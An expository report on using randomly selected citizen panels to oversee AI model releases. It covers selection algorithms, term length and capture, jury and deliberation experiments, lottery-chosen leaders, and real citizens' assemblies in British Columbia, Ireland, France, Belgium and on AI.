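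The calculation is easy with one trait, but real assemblies have quotas for several overlapping traits. Someone who is young, rural and without a degree might count toward three hard-to-fill quotas at once. Older software filled the panel one person at a time, prioritizing the quotas that were hardest to meet. As *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) pointed out, this method did not guarantee any volunteer a minimum chance of selection. Some volunteers could therefore have almost no chance of being chosen in a supposedly fair lottery.

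*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents a better method. The software assigns probabilities to complete panels that satisfy the quotas, so that individual volunteers' chances of selection are as close to equal as the quotas permit. It then draws one panel using those probabilities. Closeness to equality can be defined in different ways. One version, Leximin, makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

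Raising the lowest chances of selection does not limit the highest ones, so volunteers have a reason to lie. If very few people without degrees volunteer, a graduate can greatly improve her chance by claiming not to have one. Capping the highest chance would reduce this incentive, but *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) reports that a cap often leaves many volunteers with no chance. A company or campaign group that wanted its supporters on an AI panel could tell them which answers to give, so organisers should check claims that count towards the quotas.

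Another weakness of the 2021 method is that it may give only a few panels any chance of selection. Two volunteers could then be almost certain to serve together, or have no chance of doing so. De Azevedo and Gölz instead give every panel that meets the quotas an equal chance. Their program does this by counting the valid panels, because drawing names at random until a panel met the quotas would take far too long. It worked for 78 of the 86 real selection problems they tried.

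Their method gives individuals somewhat less equal chances of selection than Leximin, though a slower variant can fix each person's chance in advance. But the result is as unpredictable as the quotas allow, so likely members are harder to bribe before the draw. The Venetians spread the choice of doge over ten rounds for a similar reason. For a panel that could block a product worth billions of dollars, unpredictability probably matters more than a small loss of equality.

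No algorithm can balance every combination of traits. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, note that six traits with three values each produce more than 700 groups, several times the number of seats on most panels. Opinions about AI are an obvious trait to record because they affect who volunteers, but people may misreport them. Members can also drop out on or around the first day, which upsets the panel's balance. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes accounting for likely dropouts when selecting the panel.

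### Long terms, short terms and capture

A permanent body with rotating members can represent groups that are too small for a place on every panel. Kalaycı and Micha give the example of a panel of four drawn from a population in which one group makes up half, another a quarter, and two more an eighth each. The largest group gets two seats, the next gets one, and the two smallest take turns in the last seat, so every group has its fair share over two panels. But if each panel and the running total of members after every round must both be representative, the guarantees weaken quickly as the series grows. Panels can also be connected across places, and Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) propose in *Federated Assemblies* to draw the members of a larger assembly from smaller ones.

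Rotation also determines how experienced the members are and how long a developer has to win them over. A simple model shows how these effects compete. The panel again has 15 members and decides by majority, and each member serves only one term. Terms are staggered so that the same number of seats changes hands each year. Members vote to release an unsafe model 40% of the time in their first year, 30% in their second and 20% from the third year on, as they learn. But at the end of each year, every independent member has a 10% chance of coming under the developer's influence, through friendship or the hope of a job. Members who come under its influence vote for every release from then on.

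| Length of term | Seats changing each year | Average completed service | Average number of captured members | Chance of releasing an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15 | 0 years | 0 | 21% |
| 3 years | 5 | 1 year | 1.5 | 16% |
| 5 years | 3 | 2 years | 2.7 | 22% |
| 15 years | 1 | 7 years | 7.1 | 79% |

With one-year terms, the developer captures no members, but they don't know much. Three-year terms do best because most members have learned something and few have been captured. With five-year terms, capture cancels the gain from experience, and a panel with 15-year terms usually does what the developer wants.

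The best term depends on the invented figures, especially the 10%. If only 2% of independent members came under the developer's influence each year, five-year terms would do best of the four, with about 4% of unsafe models released. Shorter terms might also raise the annual risk, because a member who will soon need work has more reason to please a possible employer. Banning members from working for the developer for some years after their term would reduce that temptation.

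Staggering also removes a developer's incentive to wait for an inexperienced panel. If all 15 members started three-year terms together, the panel would be full of beginners every third year, and a developer with a doubtful model could wait for that year and face the 21% panel. With staggered terms, the mix of experience is the same every year.

The model assumes that new members are independent when they join. If the developer gains control of appointments, long terms protect the panel. The developer could install a majority in one year with one-year terms, but it would need two years with three-year terms, three with five-year terms and eight with 15-year terms. Company leaders appoint the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, which is the weakest combination against this kind of capture. If an outside body draws the members by lot from a list that the developer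 cannot edit, the developer has to win over sitting members, and terms of a few years make more sense.

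## Experiments on deliberation, juries and randomly chosen leaders

In the model of terms of office, panel members judge better as they learn, and in the model of unanimity, they vote strategically. Researchers have tested assumptions like these on volunteers, usually by comparing people who went through one procedure with people who went through another or none.

### What a weekend of deliberation changes

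A deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, surveys the same people before and after they read balanced briefings, talk in small groups with a moderator and put questions to experts. The more careful polls also survey a control group that does not deliberate, since the news can change opinions over the same few days.

America in One Room used this method in September 2019. More than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Texas discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Compared with the control group, Republican and Democratic participants moved closer together on the policies that had divided them most, and they disliked the other party less. About a year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted, which Fishkin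 and his colleagues attributed to greater political engagement. These later differences are stronger evidence that a weekend of deliberation can increase engagement than that the changes in opinion last.

Deliberative polls often include a factual quiz, and participants usually score higher on it at the end than at the start. This is encouraging for a lay panel on AI, but the quiz tends to cover the same material as the briefing, so someone who had carefully studied a one-sided briefing would also score well.

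An earlier poll in New Haven, Connecticut, better isolated the effect of discussion. All participants discussed both the expansion of the local airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns, but half started with the airport and half with taxes. The researchers questioned them between the two discussions, so they could compare people who had already discussed a subject with people who had not. Both halves had agreed to come, so self-selection could not explain the difference.

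Discussion had more effect on people's views about tax sharing, which few of them had thought about, than on their views about the airport, a familiar local dispute. The test results of an unreleased AI model are much more like tax sharing. Panel members would probably arrive with few settled views and could learn a great deal, but whoever wrote the briefing would also have more influence than on a subject they already knew.

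### Unanimous juries in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's warning that a unanimity rule can lead juries to convict more innocent people. Juries of three or six had to decide whether a jar of coloured balls was the "guilty" or the "innocent" one. Each juror saw one ball, a useful but unreliable clue to which jar it was. The researchers required either a majority or unanimity to convict, and let some juries take a straw poll first.

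When a unanimous verdict was required, many jurors voted to convict even though their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicted. But contrary to the theory, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, six jurors each have a clue that is right 70% of the time, and they consider both kinds of wrong verdict equally bad. In theory, under unanimity, jurors whose clue points to innocence should vote to convict 65% of the time. Suppose real jurors with such a clue vote to convict only half the time, and jurors who have no reason to vote against their clue do so by mistake one time in ten.

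| Jurors | Rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect strategists | Majority (4 of 6) | 7% | 74% |
| Perfect strategists | Unanimity | 19% | 52% |
| Partly strategic, with mistakes | Majority (4 of 6) | 11% | 67% |
| Partly strategic, with mistakes | Unanimity | 6% | 23% |

Small departures from the theory are enough to reverse the ranking of the two rules, because under unanimity a single stray vote prevents a conviction. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey explained their own results similarly, with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

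For a panel on AI, convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to releasing an unsafe model, and acquitting a guilty one corresponds to blocking a safe model. The experiment suggests that a unanimity rule would let through fewer unsafe models than the theory implies. In the example, though, this is partly because jurors are careless, and the rule also acquits most guilty defendants, which means blocking most safe models.

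Strategic voting does not seem to depend on knowing the odds. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015), jurors were not told how reliable their clues were, and they still voted strategically. This result addresses one objection to the other experiments, which is that their jurors know exactly how reliable their clues are, whereas nobody could tell a panel that a safety report is right 70% of the time.

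Voting order also seems to matter more than theory predicts. An extension of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicted the same problem with unanimity when jurors vote one after another, but *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that people behaved quite differently when they voted in sequence. A panel that copied the Sanhedrin, whose junior judges voted first, could therefore reach different verdicts from one that voted by secret ballot.

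Most real panels would also talk before voting. The economists Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules in groups that could or could not exchange messages. The voting rule clearly affected the outcome when members could not communicate. Communication reduced the differences between rules and improved decisions under all of them, because members mostly shared what they knew honestly. This supports Coughlan's argument that discussion can undo the damage done by a unanimity rule. If the result holds outside the laboratory, the exact voting threshold for an AI panel matters less than whether its members have different information to share.

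Some designers will still want every member to have a veto. Economists have tested a rule under which members can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto, and a proposal passes if most vote yes and nobody vetoes it. A member with mild doubts can vote no without blocking the proposal, which plain unanimity does not allow. Laboratory groups made better use of their information under this rule than under plain unanimity.

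### Groups with a leader chosen at random

Leaders can also be chosen by lottery. In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes* (1998), Haslam, McGarty and colleagues gave small groups a survival exercise, in which people have to agree on what would be most useful after a disaster such as a plane crash. Some groups had a randomly chosen leader, some picked a leader however they liked, and some were led by the member who scored highest on a leadership questionnaire.

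The groups with randomly chosen leaders did better, although their members thought they had been less effective. A second experiment had the same result, and groups with no leader also did worse than those with a randomly chosen one. Members stuck more closely to the group's decision when their leader was chosen at random. In a third experiment, Haslam and colleagues asked people who didn't know the results what they expected, and confirmed that the findings were counterintuitive.

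According to *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance*, a blog post by a university teacher, the experimenters chose these leaders by the alphabetical order of their surnames, which is not quite random. That probably made little difference, since surnames have no obvious connection with skill at the plane-crash survival exercise.

Haslam and colleagues suggest that leaders picked for their merits may assert their superiority and weaken the members' sense of being one group. If so, the effect depends on how people think the leader was chosen, and a leader picked on merit but presented as randomly chosen should do best. An undergraduate thesis, *Perceived Random Leader Selection in Work Groups* (Marsh, 2008), tested this with groups building a model out of drinking straws and found no significant effect. But it included only four groups, too few to detect anything except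 a very large difference.

In a survival exercise, everyone can contribute and a leader needs no special knowledge. The result is therefore more relevant to the chair of a citizen panel, whose job is to help others reach a decision. It does not justify choosing the head of a developer's cybersecurity team at random, since that job requires special knowledge.

### Do lotteries make leaders humbler?

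A chief executive who has beaten many rivals to the job may conclude that he deserves special treatment. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris* (2020), tested whether a lottery would prevent this. They divided 864 students in Zurich into 144 groups of six and gave everyone a quiz of 30 general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups, the top scorer became leader. In another third, the experimenters drew the leader by lot from the three highest scorers, and in the rest they drew from all six. Everyone knew which method their group used.

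The leader alone then chose how to divide some money. An equal split gave everyone 210 units, and a unit was worth about 11 cents. The leader could instead take 220 and leave the others 190 each, take 270 and leave them 130 each, or take 370 and leave them 10 each. Compared with the equal split, the most selfish choice earned the leader about $18 more and cost each of the other five about $22. Nine groups in ten had said beforehand that an equal split was right.

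Berger and colleagues define hubris as abuse of power by someone who is overconfident. They counted leaders who overestimated their quiz scores as overconfident, and choosing either of the last two options as abuse. The table gives their results, with the figures for the remaining leaders worked out by subtraction.

| How the leader was chosen | Leader's average score | Selfish splits, overconfident leaders | Selfish splits, other leaders | Selfish splits, all leaders |
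|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 15.5 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among the top three | 12.1 | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lot among all six | 11.8 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Among overconfident leaders, 39% of those who had won the job outright took a selfish share, compared with 12% of those drawn at random from the top three. This was not because people thought top scorers deserved more. The experimenters asked 168 other students what split would be fair, given how each leader was chosen and how well such leaders had scored, and few approved of either selfish option under any selection method.

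But leaders who were not overconfident were selfish more often after the mixed procedure (43% of cases) than after winning outright (20%), which almost cancels the improvement. Across all leaders, the mixed procedure produced 13 selfish splits and open competition produced 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most selfish option was slightly more common with the mixed procedure, where ten leaders chose it, than with open competition, where nine did.

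Berger and colleagues leave less confident leaders for future research because they define hubris as affecting only the overconfident, which is reasonable in a study of hubris. But a company choosing a chief executive will care about abuse of power by any leader, overconfident or not, and on these figures the lottery barely reduced abuse overall.

Another problem is that the students estimated their quiz scores after learning whether they were leaders. A leader who has just learned that she came top has good reason to raise her estimate, while one drawn from all six has learned nothing about her score. The method of selection may have affected who counted as overconfident, so the 28 and the 25 may not be quite the same kind of people. A repeat of the experiment could avoid this by asking for the estimates first.

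The paper acknowledges that students in a 45-minute session may not behave like executives. It suggests that the lottery might work even better on real chief executives, who tend to be more narcissistic than students. But narcissists could just as easily take winning a lottery as proof that they were meant to lead, and nobody has run the experiment on executives.

### Screening first, then drawing lots

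A leader chosen by lot may be incompetent, so Osterloh and Frey (2019), in *Dealing With Randomness*, recommend a mixed procedure for senior posts. The employer first shortlists candidates by ordinary competition, so that everyone on the list can do the job, and then chooses among them by lot.

Osterloh and Frey expect random selection to have several benefits besides humility. The losers can keep their self-respect, because they lost only a draw, and may cooperate better with the winner. Good candidates who dislike contests may apply, including many able women, who in experiments are less willing to compete than equally able men. A network of old friends can also no longer be sure of getting its favourite the job. Apart from the effect on hubris, they support these claims mainly by argument, and they propose testing whether more women would apply.

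In the Zurich experiment, leaders drawn at random from the top three were considerably less competent than top scorers, with 3.4 fewer correct answers on average. They got hardly more right than leaders drawn from everyone, but that comparison understates the benefit of screening because the pure lottery happened to pick unusually good students. All the students in that part of the experiment averaged only 9.9 correct answers.

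Drawing at random from the top three candidates sacrifices less ability when the pool is larger. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of six candidates is on average about 0.56 standard deviations ahead of someone drawn from the top three. With 100 candidates, the gap falls to about 0.31, because the top three are closer together. On the Zurich quiz, that would mean losing about 1.4 right answers instead of 2.6. Osterloh and Frey are therefore right that careful screening reduces the loss, at least where the employer can measure the relevant ability.

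Berger and colleagues also present a mathematical model in which a suitable mixture of screening and lottery always beats pure competition. The model assumes that any random element completely removes winners' temptation to abuse their power. Their experiment gives little support for that assumption, since more than a quarter of the leaders chosen by the mixed procedure still took a selfish share.

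The procedure also gives power to whoever draws up the shortlist, as the Medici discovered. The University of Basel, whose method inspired the experiment, faced this problem in the eighteenth century, when influential families were getting professorships for their own candidates. A law of 1718 required applicants to prove their qualifications to the university's governing body. If two or three qualified, a lottery chose one of them. If more qualified, a lottery divided the professors into three groups, each group nominated one candidate by secret ballot, and a final draw chose among the three nominees.

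A family that wanted to guarantee the result had to win over all three groups and, as in Venice, could not prepare. A shared oversight body could choose its chief inspector in the same way, with three randomly formed groups of members each nominating a qualified candidate. This would make it harder for one developer to install an ally, but it would not help if most members already favoured the developers, because all three groups would then probably nominate someone the developers liked.

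### A release decision has yet to be tested

As of 2026, no published experiment appears to have asked a lay panel to make a real decision about releasing an AI model. The closest evidence comes from people discussing public policy, including policy on chatbots in forums sponsored by Meta, and from students guessing the contents of jars. Neither shows whether 15 randomly chosen people could use a developer's test results to tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

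Researchers could test this on models already on sale by removing the names from the original safety reports, giving the reports to panels of laypeople and panels of specialists, and comparing how well each group predicted the problems that later came to light. This would be expensive, because each panel supplies only one verdict per model. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 80% accuracy to 90%, researchers would need about 200 panels of each kind if each judged one model. With 15 members per panel, that means about 3,000 laypeople and 3,000 specialists. Each panel could judge several models, but its verdicts would not be fully independent, and the results might depend on which models the researchers picked.

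Even this would miss the hardest part of the job, which is judging evidence supplied by a party that wants a particular answer. The organisers of experiments and deliberative polls generally have no stake in the outcome and want participants to be well informed. A developer waiting to release a product would have a stake, and it would hold most of the evidence. Researchers could imitate this by hiring an advocate to write the briefing for half the panels and paying the advocate a bonus for every vote to release. Comparing those panels with panels given a neutral briefing would measure how easily an interested party can mislead laypeople, and repeating the experiment with specialists would show whether expertise protects against it.

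The bonus would be tiny compared with the value of a real release. In the Zurich experiment, $18 was enough to tempt more than a quarter of the leaders into taking a selfish share, and a frontier model can be worth billions of dollars to its developer. A developer could get closer to real conditions by letting a lay panel see the same evidence as its executives and record a non-binding verdict before each release. The panel would then judge a real model under real time pressure. But the developer would have little reason to mislead or befriend the members while it could ignore their verdict, so good results would not show how well the panel would resist such efforts once it could stop a release.

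## What modern citizens' assemblies and trial juries have done

Since 2004, several governments have put real political questions to assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. Most of these assemblies could only make recommendations. Trial juries have much more power, because courts carry out their verdicts.

| Body | Who sits | How long | Question | Who has the last word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
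| British Columbia, 2004 | 160 citizens, 158 of them drawn by lot | 11 months | The province's voting system | Voters, by a 60% majority | 58% voted yes, so the old system stayed |
| Ireland, 2016–18 | 99 citizens drawn by lot, with a judge in the chair | 15 months | Abortion and four other topics | Parliament, then voters on constitutional changes | Voters lifted the abortion ban; three topics had no reply by October 2018 |
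| France, 2019–20 | 150 citizens drawn by lot | 9 months | How to cut emissions fairly | President and parliament | Disputed |
| German-speaking Belgium, since 2019 | A council of 24 and assemblies of up to 50 | Permanent | Whatever the council chooses | The regional parliament | Parliament must reply with reasons |
| US criminal jury | Usually 12 citizens | One trial | Whether the defendant is guilty | The jury, unanimously | The court carries out the verdict |

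### British Columbia's missed threshold

British Columbia convened the first modern citizens' assembly, according to *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* (Courant, 2021). The provincial government asked the members to propose a new voting system and promised to put their plan to a referendum. After months of study, public hearings and debate, they voted 146 to 7 for a system in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats.

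Because the government had promised a referendum, legislators could not quietly shelve the plan. But the government also required a 60% majority, and only 58% of voters said yes. A high threshold is defensible for a voting system, which may last for generations. Still, the people who set it had an interest in the result. In 2001 the governing party had won 77 of the 79 seats in the legislature under the existing system, also with about 58% of the vote. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%.

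Assemblies modelled on British Columbia's did worse. Only 37% of Ontario's voters supported their assembly's plan, and the Dutch government rejected its assembly's proposal without holding a vote. In Iceland, after the 2008 financial crisis, 950 randomly selected citizens spent a day picking themes for a new constitution, and 25 elected citizens then drafted it. Voters backed the text in 2012, but as Courant recounts, right-wing parties won the next election and blocked it in parliament. An AI company could similarly accept a panel's decision under one chief executive and abandon it under the next.

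### Ireland and the abortion referendum

Ireland has the strongest record of turning assemblies' recommendations into law. Its Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 brought together 66 citizens drawn by lot and 33 politicians, and one of its recommendations led to the 2015 referendum that legalised same-sex marriage. The Citizens' Assembly that began in 2016 included no politicians. Farrell, Suiter and Harris think this was probably because its first topic was abortion, which many politicians preferred to avoid (*‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation*, 2018).

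A market research company recruited the 99 members by knocking on doors, aiming to match the population by sex, age, social class and region. The members met for a weekend about once a month. They read briefings, questioned lawyers, doctors and ethicists, and heard from campaigners and women with personal experience of the law. They also talked at small tables with a trained facilitator.

At their fifth weekend on abortion, in April 2017, members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted on the Eighth Amendment, the constitutional clause that gave a pregnant woman and her unborn child an equal right to life. More than 87% opposed keeping it in full, according to South East Radio's *Citizens Assembly Recommends 8th Amendment Referendum*. Most then chose to replace or amend it rather than repeal it, and The Journal reported that 57% wanted the new text to leave the matter to parliament. In later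 ballots on when abortion should be legal, two-thirds supported access on request at least in early pregnancy, according to Amnesty International.

Campaigners had spent years calling for repeal, so the vote to replace the amendment looked like a defeat for them until later ballots showed how liberal most members were. I-CONnect's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly* attributes some of the confusion to the order of the ballots. An AI panel that voted on connected questions one at a time could easily give a misleading impression too, especially if someone leaked the first result.

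A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 66% of voters approved the change. But the government was already under pressure to act. Polls showed strong support for liberalisation, the United Nations Human Rights Committee had criticised the ban, and Katherine Zappone, an independent member of parliament, had made the issue a condition of joining the coalition. The assembly probably made it easier for nervous politicians to act, but nobody can tell whether the ban would have survived without it.

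The assembly's other topics help separate its influence from that of politics. The resolution that created it promised a government response to every recommendation. Farrell and colleagues report that by October 2018 the government had not responded at all on ageing, on how to hold referendums or on fixed-term parliaments. Organisers had used the same selection method for every topic, so that method cannot easily explain why abortion reform succeeded while these three topics got no response. The assembly did spend nine and a half days on abortion and only one on fixed-term parliaments, and the extra work may have helped. Public demand also differed, with more than 12,000 submissions on abortion and eight on fixed-term parliaments.

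This also shows how weak a duty to respond can be. The promise had no deadline, and the members had no way to enforce it after they disbanded. A developer that made the same promise to a citizen panel could delay its response until the press lost interest.

The assembly also had practical problems. Ireland did not pay the members, and only 76 of the 99 came to the first meeting and 73 to the last. Organisers had to recruit 152 people in all to keep the seats filled. In early 2018 they found that a recruiter had brought in seven members without following the rules for random selection, which cast doubt on several close votes. An AI developer that lost a close vote on a valuable model would look for this kind of mistake.

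### France and its disputed count

In 2019, after months of protests that had started over a fuel tax, the French government asked 150 randomly chosen citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. President Emmanuel Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The group, called the Citizens' Convention on Climate, made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament weakened or dropped many others.

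The government has claimed that it carried out about 100 of the proposals in whole or in part. Reporterre, an environmental news site, reviewed the list in March 2021 and concluded that the government had taken up only about 10% of them. The gap comes mainly from how each of them counted weakened proposals. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The law parliament passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes. This proposal counts as a success only if partial adoption is enough.

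The number of proposals counted as adopted also depends on when the count is made. In early 2021 a proposal to write climate protection into the constitution seemed likely to succeed, because Macron had accepted it and promised a referendum. A few months later it was abandoned when the two houses of parliament failed to agree on the wording. Counting also gives every proposal the same weight, although an information campaign matters far less than compulsory renovation of the country's homes, which the convention requested and did not get. Some of the adopted measures might also have become law without the convention.

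The convention met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, and its members gave an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how well the government had taken their proposals into account. Citizen panels at an AI company could avoid some of this argument by writing into each recommendation what would count as carrying it out and by what date. They would also need to meet again to check, since a company judging its own progress would have an incentive to overstate it.

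### A permanent council in Belgium

The governments of British Columbia, Ireland and France each chose their assembly's question and dissolved the assembly afterwards. The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a self-governing region of fewer than 80,000 people, gave both powers to citizens. In 2019 its parliament created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 members. They serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months.

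The council chooses a topic, calls a separate assembly of 25 to 50 people drawn by lot to write recommendations, and afterwards monitors what the politicians do. Council members have all sat in earlier assemblies. Parliament has to discuss each assembly's recommendations in public with the assembly's members and give reasons for any it rejects, but it can reject them all.

This division of work makes capture harder. A lobbyist who befriended the council could influence the choice of topic but would not know who would answer the question, because the organisers would not yet have drawn the assembly's members. The council also remains in place and can complain if parliament ignores a recommendation, which Ireland's assembly members could not do. In an AI company, a similar council could put a subject on the agenda that the executives would rather avoid.

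The Belgian council has produced less visible change than the Irish assemblies, at least in its early years, and Courant judged that its results did not yet equal theirs. It works on a much smaller scale, and a regional parliament can do much less than a national referendum. The parliament could also abolish the council, because it created it by ordinary law.

Since 1969, France has had a permanent body chosen by lot, the High Council of the Military Function. Its members, now 85, are randomly selected from the armed forces and represent soldiers on their working conditions. Courant calls it the first permanent randomly selected institution in the modern world. It is an encouraging precedent for staff panels in a company, because few organisations are more hierarchical than an army, although the council has no say over whom the army fights.

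### Which assemblies had influence

Assemblies had the most influence when a government needed an answer to a specific question and had a way to act on it. This was true of Ireland's votes on marriage and abortion but not of its recommendations on ageing. A promised referendum also helped, though British Columbia shows that an approval threshold can still block a proposal. Involving legislators in the drafting may help too. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* credits the permanent Paris Citizens' Assembly, where members and city legislators draft together, with longer-lasting results than one-off assemblies.

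These patterns do not prove that the features caused the influence, because governments did not decide at random when to hold an assembly. Irish parties first promised assemblies before the 2011 election to win back voters' trust after the financial crisis, according to Saintraint and Suiter (2024). Suppose a government faces 20 questions and is already willing to act on ten of them. If it sends only those ten to assemblies and then acts on eight, the assemblies will seem to have an 80% success rate even if they changed nothing. To measure the assemblies' influence, the government would have to draw lots to decide which of the 20 questions went to one, and no government seems to have tried this.

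The table of outcomes in politicalreform.ie's *What happens after a citizens assembly* (2018) shows some progress on eight of the Irish convention's ten topics four years after it finished. A reader replied that the assemblies had merely given political cover for referendums the smaller coalition parties wanted anyway, and that the government refused when the convention asked for stronger economic and social rights. The reader has a point about that refusal, but one case doesn't show that the assemblies never changed a politician's mind.

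Much of the favourable research also comes from people with a stake in the assemblies. Courant points out that a small group of researchers wrote most of the articles on the Irish cases while helping to organise or promote the assemblies they studied. Their findings may still be right, and Farrell and his co-authors openly report the poor attendance and the government's silence.

An AI developer, like a government, could choose which questions to put to a panel. It might ask about its chatbot's tone and truthfully report that it adopted every suggestion. A better measure of constraint is how often a panel makes the company do something it had said it did not want to do.

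### How trial juries keep their independence

Criminal juries regularly force the state to release people it has prosecuted. Modern juries discuss the evidence in private before they vote, whereas Athenian juries voted straight after the speeches. In the United States, jurors must normally be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. In England, a judge can eventually accept a verdict supported by 10 of the 12 jurors.

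American courts summon jurors at random from sources such as voter rolls and driving-licence records. The judge and the lawyers question them, and the judge dismisses anyone with a stake in the case or a bias that would prevent a fair verdict. Each side can also remove a limited number of people without giving a reason, though not because of their race or sex. If an AI developer could remove people without giving a reason, it could exclude the most sceptical members of a panel reviewing its decisions. An outside body should therefore decide who is dismissed from such a panel, and it should have to give reasons.

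During the trial the judge decides which evidence the jurors can hear and explains what the prosecution must prove. The jurors must not do their own research or talk about the case with outsiders, and in a few very prominent cases the court houses them in a hotel. Bribing or threatening a juror is a crime. The law also protects jurors from the judge. In 1670 an English court fined jurors who had refused to convict two Quaker preachers, and jailed those who would not pay. A higher court freed them and ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict.

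A not-guilty verdict is usually final, but a convicted defendant can appeal, and an American judge can overturn a conviction if the evidence was too weak. The law thus gives a jury more power to protect a defendant than to convict one. A developer could similarly make a panel's refusal to release a model final, but let outside inspectors challenge an approval by the panel.

### How often judges and juries agree

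Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, two professors at the University of Chicago, studied how verdicts would differ if judges decided alone. For *The American Jury* (1966), 555 judges reported the jury's verdict in 3,576 criminal trials and the verdict they would have reached themselves. The results below count each hung jury, one that cannot reach a verdict, as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

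| | Jury acquits | Jury convicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would acquit | 14% | 3% |
| Judge would convict | 19% | 64% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the trials, well above the roughly 61% expected if their verdicts were unrelated. That baseline is high because judges would have convicted 83% of defendants and juries convicted 67%.

When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Kalven and Zeisel found little sign that they disagreed because jurors misunderstood the evidence, since disagreement was no more common in trials the judges considered difficult. They argued that in close cases jurors' values influenced how they read the evidence. For instance, jurors might sympathise with a defendant or dislike the law he had broken.

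Later research gave similar results. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod (1994) studied 160 trials and found that judge and jury agreed in 74% of the criminal cases and 63% of the civil ones. Complexity again did not seem to cause disagreement. In 2005 Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues partly repeated the original study with more than 300 criminal trials in four American cities and counties. Judges and juries agreed in about three-quarters of the trials, and juries were again more lenient.

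A judge and a jury can agree and both be wrong, for example if they believe the same lying witness. The judges also often knew the jury's verdict before they recorded their own, which may have swayed some of them towards it. But the studies count against the idea that laypeople can't handle difficult evidence. They suggest that a panel of citizens judging a question about AI would often reach the same verdict as a neutral expert who had seen the same presentation.

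The jury's leniency would not necessarily carry over to AI. Jurors acquit when in doubt because the prosecution has to prove guilt. A panel with the same habit would, when in doubt, block a model if the developer had to prove it was safe and release it if critics had to prove it was dangerous.

Courts also give jurors help that a company panel would lack. Opposing sides look for weaknesses in each other's evidence, judges can order people to hand over documents, and witnesses who lie risk prison. A panel judging an AI developer's decisions would hear only the developer's side unless a well-funded opponent could demand the developer's internal test results.

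### Public assemblies on AI

Public bodies and universities have begun to hold citizens' assemblies on AI. The EPFL AI Center, a research centre at a technical university in Lausanne, held one with the University of Geneva over two weekends in November 2025. The centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on self-selection. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who completed a questionnaire, 177 offered to attend (about 2.5% of those invited) and 40 took part.

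Graduates made up 44% of the people who answered and 49% of the volunteers, and the weighted lottery reduced their share to 37.5% of the assembly. People on the political right volunteered less often, and the lottery only partly corrected this. The questionnaire also asked whether people felt positive or negative about AI, but the organisers did not use the answers to balance the assembly, so it may have contained too many enthusiasts or opponents.

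The 40 members agreed on 20 proposals. They wanted a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for human-made work and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. They also asked for secure funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL had hosted the assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied the professor who gave the main introduction to AI. By the end, the members viewed AI more favourably on average. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but a biased host could receive the same rating, because people who are gently steered may not notice. EPFL may still have been fair, since the Swiss already trusted universities far more than technology companies before the assembly met.

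Snohomish County, Washington, held its assembly in spring 2026 after press reports about local officials' use of ChatGPT. Organisers posted 15,000 invitations and delivered about 250 more by hand to social services to reach people without a permanent address. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says 40 residents began, while Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes a group of 29. If both are right, more than a quarter of the residents dropped out.

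Some members of the Snohomish County assembly arrived wanting the county to avoid AI altogether, while others feared the county would fall behind without it, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). After about 40 hours of work, they recommended that the county use AI cautiously. They said it should test each system in a pilot project first, tell residents when it uses AI, and never let AI alone decide on someone's rights or benefits. The county council had agreed beforehand to respond. According to The Daily Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, the council was expected to state which proposals it would adopt and why, and an outside group would evaluate the process.

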